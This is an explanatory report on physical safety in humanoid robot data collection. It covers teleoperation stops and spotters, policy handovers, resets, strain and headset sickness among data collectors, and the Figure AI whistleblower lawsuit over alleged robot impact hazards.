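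If the data collector needs room to walk, a rail or fence should separate that area from the robot's exclusion zone, because floor tape doesn't help someone who can't see the floor.

### Clutches and the second person

A clutch lets the data collector stop the arms quickly. In *Coordinated Humanoid Manipulation with Choice Policies* (2025), each arm moves only while the data collector holds a trigger. The researchers note that such clutches are common on industrial arms but rare on humanoids. Releasing the trigger freezes the arm while the legs keep balancing, which avoids the problem with enabling devices on legged robots. However, a game controller trigger is not an enabling device, because it has no third position that stops the robot when the data collector clenches it.

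Someone who can see the room should hold a separate stop. NVIDIA's headset guide calls for a safety operator at the keyboard, ready to press the letter O. The person in the headset can also stop the robot by pressing four controller buttons together, but the same combination starts it, so if they press it again because they aren't sure it worked, they may switch the policy back on. In NVIDIA's other guide, the operator stops the robot by typing a command, which the guide suggests keeping in the terminal's history so they can run it quickly. A spotter with a physical button would be faster than either.

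Developers can also save money by doing without a second person. Some earlier systems needed an assistant to start and end each recording. Ze and colleagues programmed TWIST2's hand controllers so that one person could do everything "without the need for any assistance". But the assistant may have been the only person who could see a colleague walk up behind the robot.

Voice commands are a weak substitute for a physical emergency stop. In *HATS* (2026), a spoken halt worked in 90% of staged collisions, and a speech recognition error caused the one failure. Recognising the command takes 1.5 seconds, during which a hand moving at 1 m/s travels 1.5 m. The system keeps a physical emergency stop as a last resort.

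The person with the button also needs practice. *Somatic Safety* (2025) describes a dance performance with robot arms in which a woman pressed her stop button and the robot froze, but she wasn't sure she had pressed it properly. She had also worried about interrupting a dancer who was enjoying the performance. A spotter may hesitate in the same way if every stop ruins a recording. In *SPARK-Remote* (2025), the operator of two robot arms aimed for competitive times while keeping emergency stops "reasonably low", because working carefully enough to avoid them took much longer. Those arms usually stopped themselves at forces above 25 N, well below the contact limits for most of the body, but a humanoid without such sensitive joints would have kept pushing.

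### Correcting a policy while it runs

Once a policy works some of the time, engineers often let it run and have a person take over when it is about to fail. They then train the policy on the recorded corrections so that it learns to recover. Hugging Face's *Human-In-the-Loop Data Collection* describes this procedure for leader and follower arms. The person watches the policy and gives a command to pause it when it goes wrong. The robot holds still while the leader arm's motors move the leader to match the robot's pose. A second command gives the person control, and the leader's motors switch off. The person steers the robot out of trouble and finishes that part of the task, then uses a third command to return control to the policy. This cycle can repeat several times in one attempt.

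If the software skips the matching step, the robot suddenly jumps to a new position. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Hand-in-the-Loop*, using a pair of robot hands holding a drill or a bread clip. When control switched directly to a person, the robot's fingers immediately copied the person's, which weren't gripping anything, so the robot often dropped the tool or let go of the drill's trigger. The researchers then had the robot copy only changes in the person's finger positions. On the bread clip task, the average jump shrank by 99.8%, and the robot kept a stable grip in nearly all trials. Dropping fewer tools also protects the feet of people standing at the table.

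A gradual takeover can be too slow in an emergency. On one robot in *I3L* (2026), control passes from the policy to the operator over two seconds, so after one second the policy still supplies half of the command. That is fine for correcting a crooked fold in a shirt, but if the robot is about to hit someone, the operator should press the stop instead of trying to steer.

Handing control back to the policy is also dangerous, because many policies plan several steps at once. The policy trained with TWIST2 carries out 48 steps at 30 steps a second, or 1.6 seconds of movement, before making a new plan. A robot that resumed an old plan would act as if the person had never moved it. In I3L, the software on one robot discards waiting plans at both handovers, and the policy makes a new one from the current camera images.

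People nearby also need to know whether the policy or a person is in control, but the robot looks the same either way. A data collector who thinks the policy is running may put down the controllers, and the robot's arms drop with them. A colleague who thinks the robot is paused may reach in to straighten a cup just as the policy resumes. The pedal in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) can add to the confusion because it switches between the policy and the person. Someone who forgets whether they have pressed it can't tell from the position of their foot. Li and colleagues also have a mode in which the person and the policy steer together, so neither is fully in control.

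A lamp on the robot could help by showing one colour when the policy is in control, another when a person is, and a third when the robot is not allowed to move. The software should set the colour from the commands that reach the motors, not from the last button someone pressed. Before returning control to the policy, the data collector should say so aloud and wait for the spotter to answer.

### Resetting the objects

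After most attempts, somebody has to reset the scene by putting the cup back, refolding the towel or picking up what the robot dropped. With TWIST2, an expert recorded 98 two-handed demonstrations in 18.5 minutes, or more than 300 an hour. Even at a tenth of that pace, six hours of recording would need about 190 resets if a person did each one. Researchers do not seem to have studied injuries during resets, although this work may bring people within reach of a powered humanoid more often than any other job.

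A timer is a poor way to manage resets. In Hugging Face's recording program, the user sets fixed durations for each episode and each reset. When a person controls the robot, a late reset is mostly a nuisance, because the operator can wait. But if a policy starts when the time is up, the robot may reach for a cup that someone is still holding.

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a better approach. When anyone crosses a light curtain, the robot must come to a balanced standstill and stay there until a person confirms that it can move again. But a humanoid can't always stop safely in mid-movement. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026), researchers trained software to judge whether a robot could stop safely from its current state, and used it on a G1. A lab without such software should have the robot stand still before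 anyone approaches.

A safe reset could go like this:

1. The data collector moves the robot's empty hands away from the table and releases the clutch. The hands should come to rest on a support if possible, because NVIDIA warns that a G1's hands may sink after several minutes when its motors get hot.
2. The operator puts the robot in a standstill that blocks all commands from the headset, the leader arm and the policy. If the robot's pelvis is bolted to a stand and its arms have brakes, the operator cuts power to the arms instead.
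3. The resetter waits for the lamp to change, then approaches from the side of the table opposite the robot. They keep their head out of reach of its hands and don't lean on it.
4. After leaving the exclusion zone, the resetter presses a confirmation button outside it. Nobody else may press the button for them.
5. The data collector matches the robot's pose again before taking control.

If this adds ten seconds to each of 190 resets, it takes about half an hour a day, and people will be tempted to skip it. Reducing the number of resets is better than relying on discipline. With a tray of ten cups, the resetter makes one visit for every ten attempts. A sliding table can bring the objects out to the resetter. For some tasks, the data collector can also record the reverse movement, so the robot puts the cup back itself and the lab gets a second set of demonstrations.

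### What published systems report

Most of the safeguards researchers describe are software: matched poses, holds after a lost signal and limits on joint speed. Researchers say much less about where people stood or who held the emergency stop. Carnegie Mellon University's *System Implementation*, a student team's account of training a G1 to pick up boxes, describes more than 150 headset recordings for a single task but mentions no measures to protect people.

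Nobody appears to have counted how often papers on teleoperation leave such measures out. The closest evidence is in *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of large policies meant to work on many robots. For the survey, three researchers sorted 21 systems or groups of methods by the main work left to do on a new robot, and placed none under safe stopping and recovery. Domae and colleagues stress that this means the problem has not yet become a central research topic, not that it is solved.

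A lab may use a spotter and a fence without writing about them, but other labs that copy its published system can only copy what is in the instructions. Ze and colleagues released everything needed to reproduce TWIST2. Their paragraph on safe control starts from the fact that humanoids are brittle. It explains how to pause the robot and resume without a sudden movement, but doesn't mention how far away people should stand.

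## From 2023: Strain and sickness among people who record the data

Data collectors bear the weight of the equipment they wear and repeat the same movement for hours, and headsets make some of them sick. Nobody seems to have published injury rates for this work, so most of the evidence is what workers have told reporters.

### Tesla's Optimus laboratory

Tesla began hiring people to record movements for its humanoid, Optimus, well before the robot could do useful work. *Tesla Hires Workers to Train Humanoid Robot Optimus Using Motion Capture* (EVXL, 2024) reported that the company had hired more than 50 people for the role within a year. *Tesla is hiring workers for $48 an hour to wear motion-capture suits* (Rogelberg, 2024) described one of the job advertisements. Applicants had to be able to walk for over seven hours a day, carry up to 30 pounds (14 kg) and wear a headset for long periods.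 They also had to be between 170 and 180 cm tall, presumably to suit the equipment or the robot.

In June 2025 Tesla began moving from suits and teleoperation to cameras. eWeek's *Tesla's Robot Optimus Has a New Training Strategy* (2025) describes a helmet and backpack with five cameras that film the wearer doing jobs such as folding a T-shirt. Dozens of workers performed such movements hundreds of times a day, according to *Optimus Subprime*, Futurism's summary of Business Insider's reporting.

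A November 2025 Business Insider article is based on interviews with five current and former workers. They described eight-hour shifts and a backpack weighing 30 to 40 pounds (14 to 18 kg). One worker reported a back injury that led to medical leave, and workers described neck and back injuries among colleagues. They also described severe motion sickness from the headsets, which was worst when the robot fell while they were controlling it. Tesla did not respond to Business Insider.

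Five people can't show how common these injuries are, and a back injury can have several causes. But the accounts are plausible, since the heaviest packs weighed a third more than the load in the 2024 advertisement.

### Training centres in China

The largest workforce is probably in China. SiliconANGLE's *China is employing armies of human 'cyber laborers' to train humanoid robots* (2026) cites a Rest of World investigation that found more than 40 state-backed training centres, about two dozen of them fully operational. One Shanghai company employed hundreds of young people, who wore headsets and exoskeletons while they folded clothes or opened and closed a microwave door hundreds of times. A 20-year-old part-timer there called the work "a fine gig", though a bit boring.

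Nearly 200 trainers work with 100 robots at a single centre in Beijing, according to *Do androids dream of domestic feats?* (Hou, 2026). One trainer there said she repeats the same movements for eight hours a day. "The robot doesn't know what fatigue is, but I do," she joked, as quoted by All About Industries. At a centre in Hubei, a trainer gets only about three and a half hours of usable data from an eight-hour day, according to the Gansu provincial government's *Robot "teachers" preparing China's humanoids for real-world jobs*. He spends the rest of the day correcting movements and repeating failed attempts, which tires his arms just as much.

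Hou writes for a state newspaper, and official outlets have little reason to look for injuries. Workers spoke more openly in TMTPost's *日薪120元，我给机器人当“老师”*, interviews from October 2026 with four data collectors and a team manager. The table shows what the collectors wore and what bothered them. The collector in Chongqing described two jobs.

| Job | Equipment | Reported complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Household chores, Shanxi | Headset, battery backpack, gripper in each hand | Sore shoulders, wrists and neck |
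| Teleoperation, Beijing | Headset | Tired arms when a task keeps them raised |
| Moving dishes and labelling parcels, Guangzhou | Headset, later also a heavy glove | Sore neck, pressure on glasses, sweaty hand |
| Earlier job, Chongqing | Headset, battery backpack, two grippers of 0.5 to 0.6 kg each | Aching back, painful hands |
| Filming chores at home, Chongqing | Head camera of about 250 g | Dizziness |

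None of the four reported a diagnosed injury. The Shanxi worker's body adapted after about a week, but the worker quit after a month, and many colleagues had left within two weeks. With high turnover, a survey of current staff will understate the job's physical strain if the people with the sorest shoulders leave first.

Other accounts are similar. For Huxiu's *具身智能数据采集员* (2026), a recent graduate spent a day steering a two-armed robot with hand controllers, from 9:00 to 18:30 with almost no rest. It felt like a game at first, but after a while the fun was gone and the graduate's wrist was sore. Part-timers could choose a night shift, and the recruiter let them also hold a daytime job as long as they looked after their health, so someone with both jobs may start recording after eight hours of other work.

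### How the equipment strains the body

A load strains the body more the further it is from the joint supporting it. If a 70 kg person wears a 16 kg backpack whose centre is 20 cm behind their spine, the pack shifts their combined centre of mass back by about 4 cm, so they lean forward to compensate.

Carrying the pack is harder when the wearer bends over a bed or a low table. If they bend so far that the pack's centre is 20 cm in front of their lower back, its weight of 157 newtons produces a turning force of about 31 newton-metres. The muscles along the spine pull from only about 5 cm behind the joints, so they need 630 newtons to hold the pack, on top of the force they need to hold up the trunk. A hip belt takes weight off the shoulders while the wearer is upright, but helps much less when they bend this far.

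The same effect makes a light headset tiring. A head weighs about 4.5 kg, but its centre of mass is only about 2 cm in front of the joint at the top of the neck. A 500 g headset sits about 12 cm in front of that joint, so it adds about two-thirds as much turning force as the head itself. The muscles at the back of the neck have to resist that force all day. A counterweight behind the head can cancel it, but the neck then carries more weight.

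Holding the arms up is tiring even with empty hands. A 70 kg person's arm weighs about 3.5 kg, and when it is stretched out in front, its centre of mass is about 30 cm from the shoulder. The shoulder must therefore supply about 10 newton-metres of torque, and a 0.55 kg gripper adds another 3.5. Keeping the upper arm at the side and bending the elbow to a right angle cuts the total by about two-thirds, so lowering the table may help more than buying lighter grippers.

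A muscle that stays tense also squeezes its blood vessels, so it gets less oxygen and clears waste more slowly. Alternately tightening and relaxing the muscle pumps blood through it. This is why holding a robot's hand still over a box can be more tiring than carrying the box across the room.

Repetition adds a different kind of strain, because tendons slide and stretch with every grip and need time to recover. The Beijing worker in TMTPost's interviews could record 200 demonstrations of an easy task in one afternoon. If each took five squeezes of the controller, one hand would make 1,000 squeezes. Clumsy equipment adds to the repetition. In Shanxi, thin clothes often slipped out of the grippers, and the worker had to restart the recording.

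### Why headsets make people sick

The inner ear detects when the head turns or speeds up, and the brain expects to see matching movement. In a teleoperation headset, the view often doesn't match. If someone turns their head at 60 degrees per second and the robot's camera follows 0.2 seconds late, the picture is 12 degrees behind. This mismatch is the usual explanation for the nausea and dizziness of motion sickness.

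The conflict is extreme when a robot falls. By the earlier estimate for a 1.8 m robot, the last 45 degrees of a fall take about a quarter of a second, so the operator sees the room swing past at an average of about 180 degrees per second while their inner ear senses that they are standing still. This fits the Tesla workers' complaint that falls were the worst part. Software could reduce the conflict by fading out the picture as soon as the robot's tilt sensor detects a fall, since the operator can rarely use it by then.

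People vary greatly in how long they can wear a headset. The manager in TMTPost's interviews, who runs a team in Jiangsu, found that some people could not last an hour in one weighing about 500 g, while others were fine all day. Some team members left because of dizziness.

The closest controlled evidence comes from office work. *Quantifying the Effects of Working in VR for One Week* (Biener et al., 2022) compared 16 people's work in a headset with their work at an ordinary desk, for five eight-hour days in each setting. Results were worse in the headset on most measures, and the researchers found worrying levels of sickness. Two participants dropped out on the first day because of migraine, nausea or anxiety. Those who stayed seemed to get over some of the initial discomfort. Their virtual screens mostly stayed still, so the view from a moving robot would probably be harder to tolerate.

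Sensory conflict can't explain every complaint. The Chongqing worker got dizzy while wearing a head camera, which doesn't show its wearer a picture. The pressure of the strap, heat, or bending down and straightening up dozens of times may have caused the dizziness, but nobody appears to have investigated.

### Recording without a robot

Many data collectors never work with a robot. Some do tasks with hand-held grippers shaped like a robot's, which record the path of each hand. Others wear gloves that measure how their hands move, or film their hands with a camera on the head or chest. The Guangzhou worker recorded data for months without seeing a robot at work.

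Recording data without a robot removes the danger of being hit by one or caught under it, so no gantry or exclusion zone is needed. But workers still repeat the movements, and may carry more than they would in teleoperation. A teleoperated robot holds the object, whereas a person using two hand-held grippers lifts both the grippers and the object. When Tesla changed its method, workers no longer experienced a conflict between seen and felt motion, but they had to carry a pack weighing up to 18 kg.

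Without a robot, people can also record data almost anywhere. TechSpot reported that Tesla planned to extend its data collection from California to its car factory in Austin. it-daily's *Robotic Training Made in Germany* describes a plan to have selected workers at Tesla's factory in Grünheide, near Berlin, wear backpack-mounted cameras. The factory has confirmed that it has been collecting data since August 2026, according to MOZ's *Tesla in Grünheide* (2026).

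A backpack may be more dangerous on a factory floor than in a laboratory, because it sticks out where the wearer can't see it and could catch on a rack or a moving conveyor. A worker who has to keep both hands in the camera's view may also hold them differently around a machine. Neither seems to have caused a reported accident so far.

*These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (Hadid and Khandekar, 2026) reports that employers in India are asking factory workers to film their jobs with GoPro cameras. *From chopping vegetables to folding clothes, Indian workers are teaching AI-powered robots* (Devadasan, 2026) describes people there who earn money by filming household chores. In China, people who record with worn sensors in factories, shops and homes earn about 20 yuan an hour, according to The Standard's *China's embodied AI boom fuels demand for human-collected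 training data*. A Rest of World article republished by Scroll.in mentions workers at a care home and a kiwifruit farm. The Chinese retailer JD.com plans to involve 100,000 employees and 500,000 outside workers in data collection.

At that scale, even a rare injury would affect many people, and someone working at home has no colleague to notice that they are unsteady. The Chongqing worker's employer checks the recordings for lighting, framing and the size of the movements, so it could miss a worker who is in pain but still lays the bed sheet flat.

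For some tasks, such recordings can fully replace robot data, so a company could keep the people who collect data for those tasks away from robots altogether. Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Manipulation Interface*, trained policies only on recordings from hand-held grippers and ran them on robot arms. Head-camera video is harder to use because a human hand differs from a robot's and the video doesn't record how hard the person pressed. Kareer and colleagues (2024), in *EgoMimic*, combined such video with teleoperation data and got better results than with robot data alone, but still needed the robot data.

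None of this equipment records how a humanoid keeps its balance while it reaches or lifts. Engineers can train balance in simulation, but they still have to test the result on a real robot. Recording without a robot will therefore probably reduce, but not eliminate, the time people spend beside humanoids.

### Limits on load and time

The most effective measure is to take the weight off the worker. At a fixed table, the computer and batteries can sit on a shelf, with an overhead cable to the cameras. For work that involves walking, a company should first ask whether it needs five cameras and a heavy pack, since others collect data with a 250 g head camera. The lighter equipment may record less detail, but the company can compare that loss with the strain on workers' backs.

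There is no simple weight limit to copy. NIOSH's lifting equation starts from a maximum of 23 kg for a two-handed lift in ideal conditions and lowers it for awkward or frequent lifts. An 18 kg pack is below that maximum, but the equation covers lifting a load and putting it down, not wearing it for eight hours. The pack is about a third of a 55 kg worker's body weight. A company that can't avoid a pack should start with short sessions and a much lighter load, fit a hip belt, and ask about pain at the end of each day.

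Equipment should also adjust to the person. Huxiu's recruiter asked applicants for their height and weight because the recording gloves came in a fixed size. Hiring only people who fit the gloves is cheaper than buying more sizes, but even a slightly oversized glove makes its wearer grip harder.

The Beijing company in TMTPost's interviews requires people wearing headsets to rest for 15 minutes after every 45 minutes of work. With an hour for lunch, its working day still includes six hours of recording. Oculus, which made early consumer headsets, told users to take a break of 10 to 15 minutes every half hour, even if they felt fine. Half an hour is a sensible starting point for new staff, because some people on the Jiangsu team could not manage an hour.

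Breaks should be set by a timer that nobody can remove without others noticing. In Guangzhou, the recording equipment ran for two hours on a charge, so workers had to stop while it recharged. The company then supplied external batteries, which let workers work for more than four hours without a break.

Rotating between tasks helps only if the next task uses different muscles. Someone who moves from folding towels to stacking cups still has their arms raised. Checking recordings at a desk for an hour would rest their shoulders, as would preparing objects at a low table outside the exclusion zone.

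Screening can keep some people from getting sick. Huxiu's recruiter asked whether applicants had worn a headset or been to a cinema with moving seats. But people who need the money may not admit to feeling ill, and some won't know how they react. A short paid trial would be more reliable, with a promise of other work for anyone who feels sick. They could, for example, control the robot while watching it directly from behind a fence or a window. Anyone who is still dizzy after taking off a headset should not reset objects near a robot or act as spotter until the dizziness passes.

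Workers also need to be able to stop without losing pay. In Shanxi, the company required at least three usable hours of recordings a day and paid a monthly bonus to those with the most. New collectors may have only 70 to 80% of their recordings accepted, so at 75% they would have to record for four hours to get three usable ones. Someone who takes off the headset at the first sign of nausea falls behind and is less likely to win the bonus.

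A fairer system would pay for the whole shift, including breaks and sessions cut short by pain or sickness. It could still reward quality by measuring the share of usable recordings instead of total hours. Workers should also be able to refuse a piece of equipment. When Tesla asked employees to wear motion-sensor suits in 2026, strong discontent forced managers to change their plans, according to Sky TG24's *Protesta dei lavoratori Tesla contro l'addestramento dei robot Optimus* (2026). A part-timer paid by the day has much less power to object.

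## From 2024: Test-floor procedures and the Figure AI lawsuit

Even safety staff may find it hard to raise concerns about a danger. Robert Gruendel joined the Californian humanoid maker Figure AI as a safety engineer in October 2024 and lost his job less than eleven months later. He sued the company in federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). His complaint describes a humanoid company's test floor in unusual detail, but it gives only his side of the dispute.

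### What Gruendel alleges

Gruendel alleges that in his first week he found no formal safety procedures, incident-reporting system or process for assessing the robots' risks. He says the only other person looking after worker safety was an outside contractor who knew chip factories but not robots. The chief executive, Brett Adcock, and the chief engineer, Kyle Edelberg, approved Gruendel's safety plan but allegedly told him they disliked written product requirements. Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* quotes the complaint at length.

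In July 2025 Gruendel tested how hard the company's Figure 02 robot could hit. He alleges that it moved at "super-human speed" and hit with twenty times the force needed to cause pain. He calculated that this was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. He says he warned Adcock that the robot could cause severe permanent injury and got no answer. He then allegedly told Edelberg that Figure had to immediately move staff away from the robots.

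The complaint alleges two near misses. In one, a malfunctioning robot narrowly missed an employee standing next to it when it punched a refrigerator, leaving a gash a quarter of an inch (6 mm) deep in the steel door. In the other, a robot came within two feet (60 cm) of kicking someone in the head, according to *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025), blogger Mike Kalil's summary of the complaint. Gruendel also alleges that employees stood close to robots without barriers, training or reliable emergency stops.

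Gruendel says he pushed for an emergency stop to protect these employees, and that Figure cooperated at first but later dropped the work to certify it. Landymore reports in *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs* that safety meetings with Adcock allegedly went from weekly to quarterly. Gruendel also alleges that in August he discovered Figure had removed another safety feature because Edelberg didn't like how it looked. Figure dismissed him on 2 September 2025 and, he says, gave a "change in business direction" as the reason.

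### Figure's reply and the state of the case

A spokesperson told CNBC that Figure fired Gruendel for poor performance, called his claims false and said the company would "thoroughly discredit" them in court. Gruendel says Figure gave him a different reason when it dismissed him, and that he had received a $10,000 raise and a favourable review weeks earlier. His account makes poor performance harder to believe, but managers sometimes give a softer reason when they dismiss someone, and a court would need to see the company's records.

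Figure could also point to Gruendel's public statements. The company profile *Figure* (Zou, Parikh and Segal, 2025), published by an investor's research arm, drew on his LinkedIn posts to describe plans for redundant torque sensors, protection against falls and certified override systems. In June 2025 he praised Figure's "safety-forward approach" in a post about its battery. But these are product features, and a company can design them well and still let people stand too close to its robots.

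Figure might also argue that writing the missing procedures was Gruendel's job. The strength of that argument would depend largely on whether he had the authority and support to introduce them, and the two sides are likely to disagree about that.

The court may not need to decide how hard the robot hits. DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that Gruendel is suing for wrongful termination and for retaliation under two sections of California's labour code. Under one of those sections, a dismissal within 90 days of a protected complaint is presumed to be retaliation unless the employer rebuts this. Any complaint Gruendel made in July or August falls within that period. According to McCormack Law Firm's *California Engineer at Figure AI Claims He Was Fired in Retaliation*, an employee needs only a reasonable belief that there is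 a problem. Gruendel could therefore win even if his force figures are wrong, though accurate figures would not guarantee that he wins.

By 6 December 2026 no trial had tested any of his claims, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026). The press does not appear to have reported a ruling or a counterclaim, although it rarely covers procedural orders.

### What the impact test could show

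An impact gauge records how the force changes during a blow, and testers usually report the peak. News reports of Gruendel's test give ratios instead of newtons, so the actual force depends on which pain threshold he used. The table converts his claims to newtons, assuming he used the standard's force limits for brief contact. The last column uses the spring formula for impacts to estimate how fast a 3 kg arm would have to hit that part of the body to produce that force.

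| Limit used | Twenty times the limit | Skull fracture force if the blow was over twice as strong | Speed of a 3 kg arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face, 65 N | 1,300 N | Under 650 N | 3.6 m/s |
| Skull and forehead, 130 N | 2,600 N | Under 1,300 N | 5.0 m/s |
| Chest, 280 N | 5,600 N | Under 2,800 N | 21 m/s |

In laboratory tests, skulls from dead donors have fractured at forces from about 2,000 N to over 10,000 N, depending on where they were hit and with what. Using either of the head limits, the robot's blow would be less than twice the lowest fracture force. The chest limit would give 5,600 N, more than twice the lowest, but would imply a speed of 21 m/s, which is implausibly fast for a robot arm. A gauge as stiff as a skull would register 5,600 N at about 8 m/s, a more believable speed.

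Gruendel's two claims are therefore hard to reconcile if both refer to the force of the same blow. They may be consistent if "twenty times" refers to pressure, or if he used a different threshold. Either way, the robot could be very dangerous. A hand 0.7 m from the shoulder reaches 5 m/s when the shoulder rotates at slightly more than one revolution per second, and the bones of the face break much more easily than the skull.

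Several other details would change the result:

- **The striking part.** A force of 2,600 N through a knuckle that touches 1 cm² of skin produces twenty times the pressure of the same force through a 20 cm² palm. An Olympic boxer's gloved punch averages about 3,400 N and rarely breaks a skull, partly because the glove spreads the force.
- **Padding.** A pad that makes the contact a quarter as stiff halves the peak force, so the test should use whatever covering the robot wears at work.
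- **The gauge's mounting.** A head can move away from a blow, but a gauge bolted to a wall can't. For a 3 kg arm and a gauge as stiff as a skull, this raises the reading by about 30%.
- **The sensor's speed.** The force on such a gauge peaks about 7 milliseconds after contact. A sensor that takes a reading every 10 milliseconds could miss the peak and make the robot seem safer than it is.
- **The commanded speed.** If Gruendel ran the arm as fast as its motors allowed, the result describes a malfunction, not a normal day's work. That is still the right test for a robot whose speed limit is not a certified safety function.

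The damage to the refrigerator is weak evidence of the robot's force, because the door was probably thin sheet steel over foam, which dents easily. The more important point is that, if the account is accurate, someone was standing within reach of a robot whose movements nobody could predict.

### Assessing the risks in writing

At the University of Illinois, a faculty sponsor who wants to use a robot arm in the shared robotics lab has to complete a hazard assessment and get a committee's approval before any experiment. If people will work close to the robot, the sponsor also has to file a plan for teaching them to avoid collisions and pinch points.

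The university's engineering safety guidance tells assessors to pair each task with its hazards, then judge the risk and choose a measure for each pair. For a humanoid, part of the assessment could look like this:

| Task | Hazard | Measure | Reassess when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unhooking the tether | The robot falls on the helper | Quick-release hook with a long cord | The balance software changes |
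| Putting a cup back | A hand hits the resetter's face | Standstill that blocks all commands | The table or the camera moves |
| First run of a new policy | The robot kicks or punches | Nobody within reach, tether attached | Every new policy |
| Packing the robot away | The knee traps a finger | Battery out before folding the legs | The lab gets a new model |

Organising the assessment by task makes sense because a robot's danger depends on what people are doing beside it. Most of the American deaths that Layne found happened during maintenance, which an assessment of normal operation would miss. But there is little direct evidence that written assessments prevent injuries in robot labs. An old assessment can also give false confidence, which the last column is meant to prevent.

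### Training and access

The Illinois lab requires general safety training and project-specific training, and the sponsor has to log who took the project training and when. The University of Illinois also recommends training for each role, refresher courses and a list of authorised users. At a humanoid company, that list should include data collectors, temporary staff and anyone who only comes in to adjust a camera.

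Accident reports support training people to stop the robot. Urada's colleagues at Kawasaki could have cut the power by opening a fence, but they didn't know that. Trainees should therefore have to stop a robot that is suspended from a gantry before they are allowed onto the test floor, and do so again whenever the controls change.

Training by itself is weak protection. The die-casting operator who died in 1984 after crossing a safety rail had recently finished a robotics course.

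### Roles and the hand on the stop

The Illinois lab requires a "safety buddy" to be present whenever an arm moves autonomously. People must announce a movement loudly before starting it, and everyone nearby must pay attention and not wear headphones. A data collector in a headset can't do this, so someone else has to watch the room for them.

A whiteboard beside the exclusion zone could list the operator, the spotter and the person in charge of the session. If the spotter leaves to answer a call, the session should stop until another spotter's name is on the board. The death of Robert Williams, whom nobody was watching, and the reported rescue of the engineer at Tesla's Texas factory support having someone present who knows how to stop the robot. But these two cases don't show how often a spotter prevents an injury.

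The rule about keeping a hand on the stop when new code runs means the spotter doesn't have to find the button, but they still need time to react. If that takes half a second, a robot hand moving at 5 m/s could travel 2.5 m, which is further than its arm can reach, so the punch would be over before the robot received the command. A stop can prevent a second punch or keep the robot from walking into someone, but only distance or a barrier protects people from the first blow. This is why Gruendel's alleged request to move staff away was more urgent than the emergency stop.

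The stop also has to work when someone presses it. To certify one, outside experts examine its circuits and software to establish how often it could fail. A lab can't easily replace this examination with testing, because it would need about 3,000 presses in a row without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the stop fails less than once in 1,000 presses. Even that test would cover only the faults that happened to occur during it. An uncertified stop may work well, but having one isn't a good reason for people to stand closer to a robot.

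The Illinois lab has a stricter rule for arms that can't meet the contact limits. Everyone must stay outside the workspace during any autonomous movement. Fraunhofer IPA's measurements suggest that even a small walking humanoid can't meet those limits. Such a rule would have kept anyone from standing next to the robot when it allegedly hit the refrigerator.

### The check before a session

Before using an arm, people in the Illinois lab look for damage, spilled fluid, broken wires and loose cables. They put on safety glasses, tie back long hair and remove scarves and loose sleeves. A humanoid team should add these checks:

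1. The floor is clear, and everyone knows where the exclusion zone ends.
2. The tether, hook and straps are undamaged.
3. The battery has enough charge for the session.
4. The software version on the robot matches the one on the session sheet.
5. Each stop works while the robot is hanging.
6. Everyone has said aloud what their role is.

The university recommends limiting each procedure to nine steps and keeping a copy where people work. A full gantry session takes more than nine steps, so a lab could write separate procedures for start-up, testing and recovery.

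Operator errors at the DARPA contests suggest that such checklists are useful. The item "Robot standing?" would have helped IHMC's team at the 2013 trials.

The evidence from surgery is better but mixed. After eight hospitals around the world adopted a surgical checklist, the death rate among their surgical patients fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. When hospitals across Ontario later adopted checklists, the death rate barely changed, possibly because some teams ticked the boxes without doing the checks. A robot team can make that harder by including actions with a visible result in its checklist, such as pressing the stop button and watching the robot go limp.

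### Reviewing new software

The Illinois rules for robot arms call for extra caution the first time a movement runs and after a collision, but they don't mention reviewing software updates. A humanoid lab needs to review them because an update can change how the robot moves and even which buttons stop it, as one did on the G1.

Reading the code is not enough to review a trained policy, because the policy consists of millions of numbers that no reviewer can interpret. The reviewer can still check whether the speed and torque limits apply and whether the policy expects the joints in the same order as the robot reports them. If two joints are swapped, a policy that worked in simulation may send the knee's command to the hip.

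A second engineer should ask these questions, because the person who made a mistake is likely to overlook it again. The change sheet can be short, listing the new version number, what changed, how to go back to the old version, and who checked the change. New software should then run in simulation, on the hanging robot, and on the floor with a slack tether before anyone takes the tether off.

This approach has limits. IHMC's robot fell on the stairs partly because of a bug that its tests had missed. A review can reduce the number of unexpected failures, but people should still stand where a failure can't hurt them.

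### Near misses and the right to halt a test

Gruendel says he created a survey in which employees could anonymously report injuries, near misses and other safety problems. According to Landymore's account of the complaint, some employees began telling Gruendel their concerns directly instead. They may have wanted a reply, which is hard to give to an anonymous report. Anonymity also prevents an investigator from asking follow-up questions, such as where someone was standing.

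Confidential reports that include the reporter's name avoid both problems. In American aviation, NASA collects reports from pilots and others, can call them back with questions, and removes their names before sharing what it learns. A robot company could have a safety engineer receive the reports and pass them on without names. Removing names would not hide identities in a team of four, though, because everyone will know who was holding the emergency stop.

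A useful log entry records the robot, the software version, where people stood, how close the robot came and what stopped it. For the alleged kick, such a log would show whether a robot running the same software had kicked before and whether anyone had changed the software since. The robot can record part of this automatically by saving the last 30 seconds of video and joint data whenever it falls, hits something or receives a stop command.

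A large company can't rely on memory in place of a log of near misses. Adcock said in November 2026 that Figure had "well over a thousand" robots on a campus with 700 to 800 staff. If each of 1,000 robots had one near miss a year, there would be about four every working day. Managers should not reward teams for reporting few near misses, because the easiest way to lower the count is to stop reporting.

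The Illinois lab keeps an emergency stop within reach of everyone working with a robot, so any of them can halt it. But people also need to know that pressing it won't get them into trouble. A spotter may hesitate to press it because that would ruin a recording, and an engineer in front of a visiting investor has much more reason to hesitate.

Anyone on the floor should therefore be able to halt a test without giving a reason, but only the person in charge should restart it, after finding out why it stopped. Managers can show they want people to use this right by thanking them for false alarms. Gruendel alleges that a vice president at Figure told him his safety requirements would be ignored because Adcock "would shoot us if we did it". A written right to stop a test won't help much if employees believe something like that.

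### The case for working quickly

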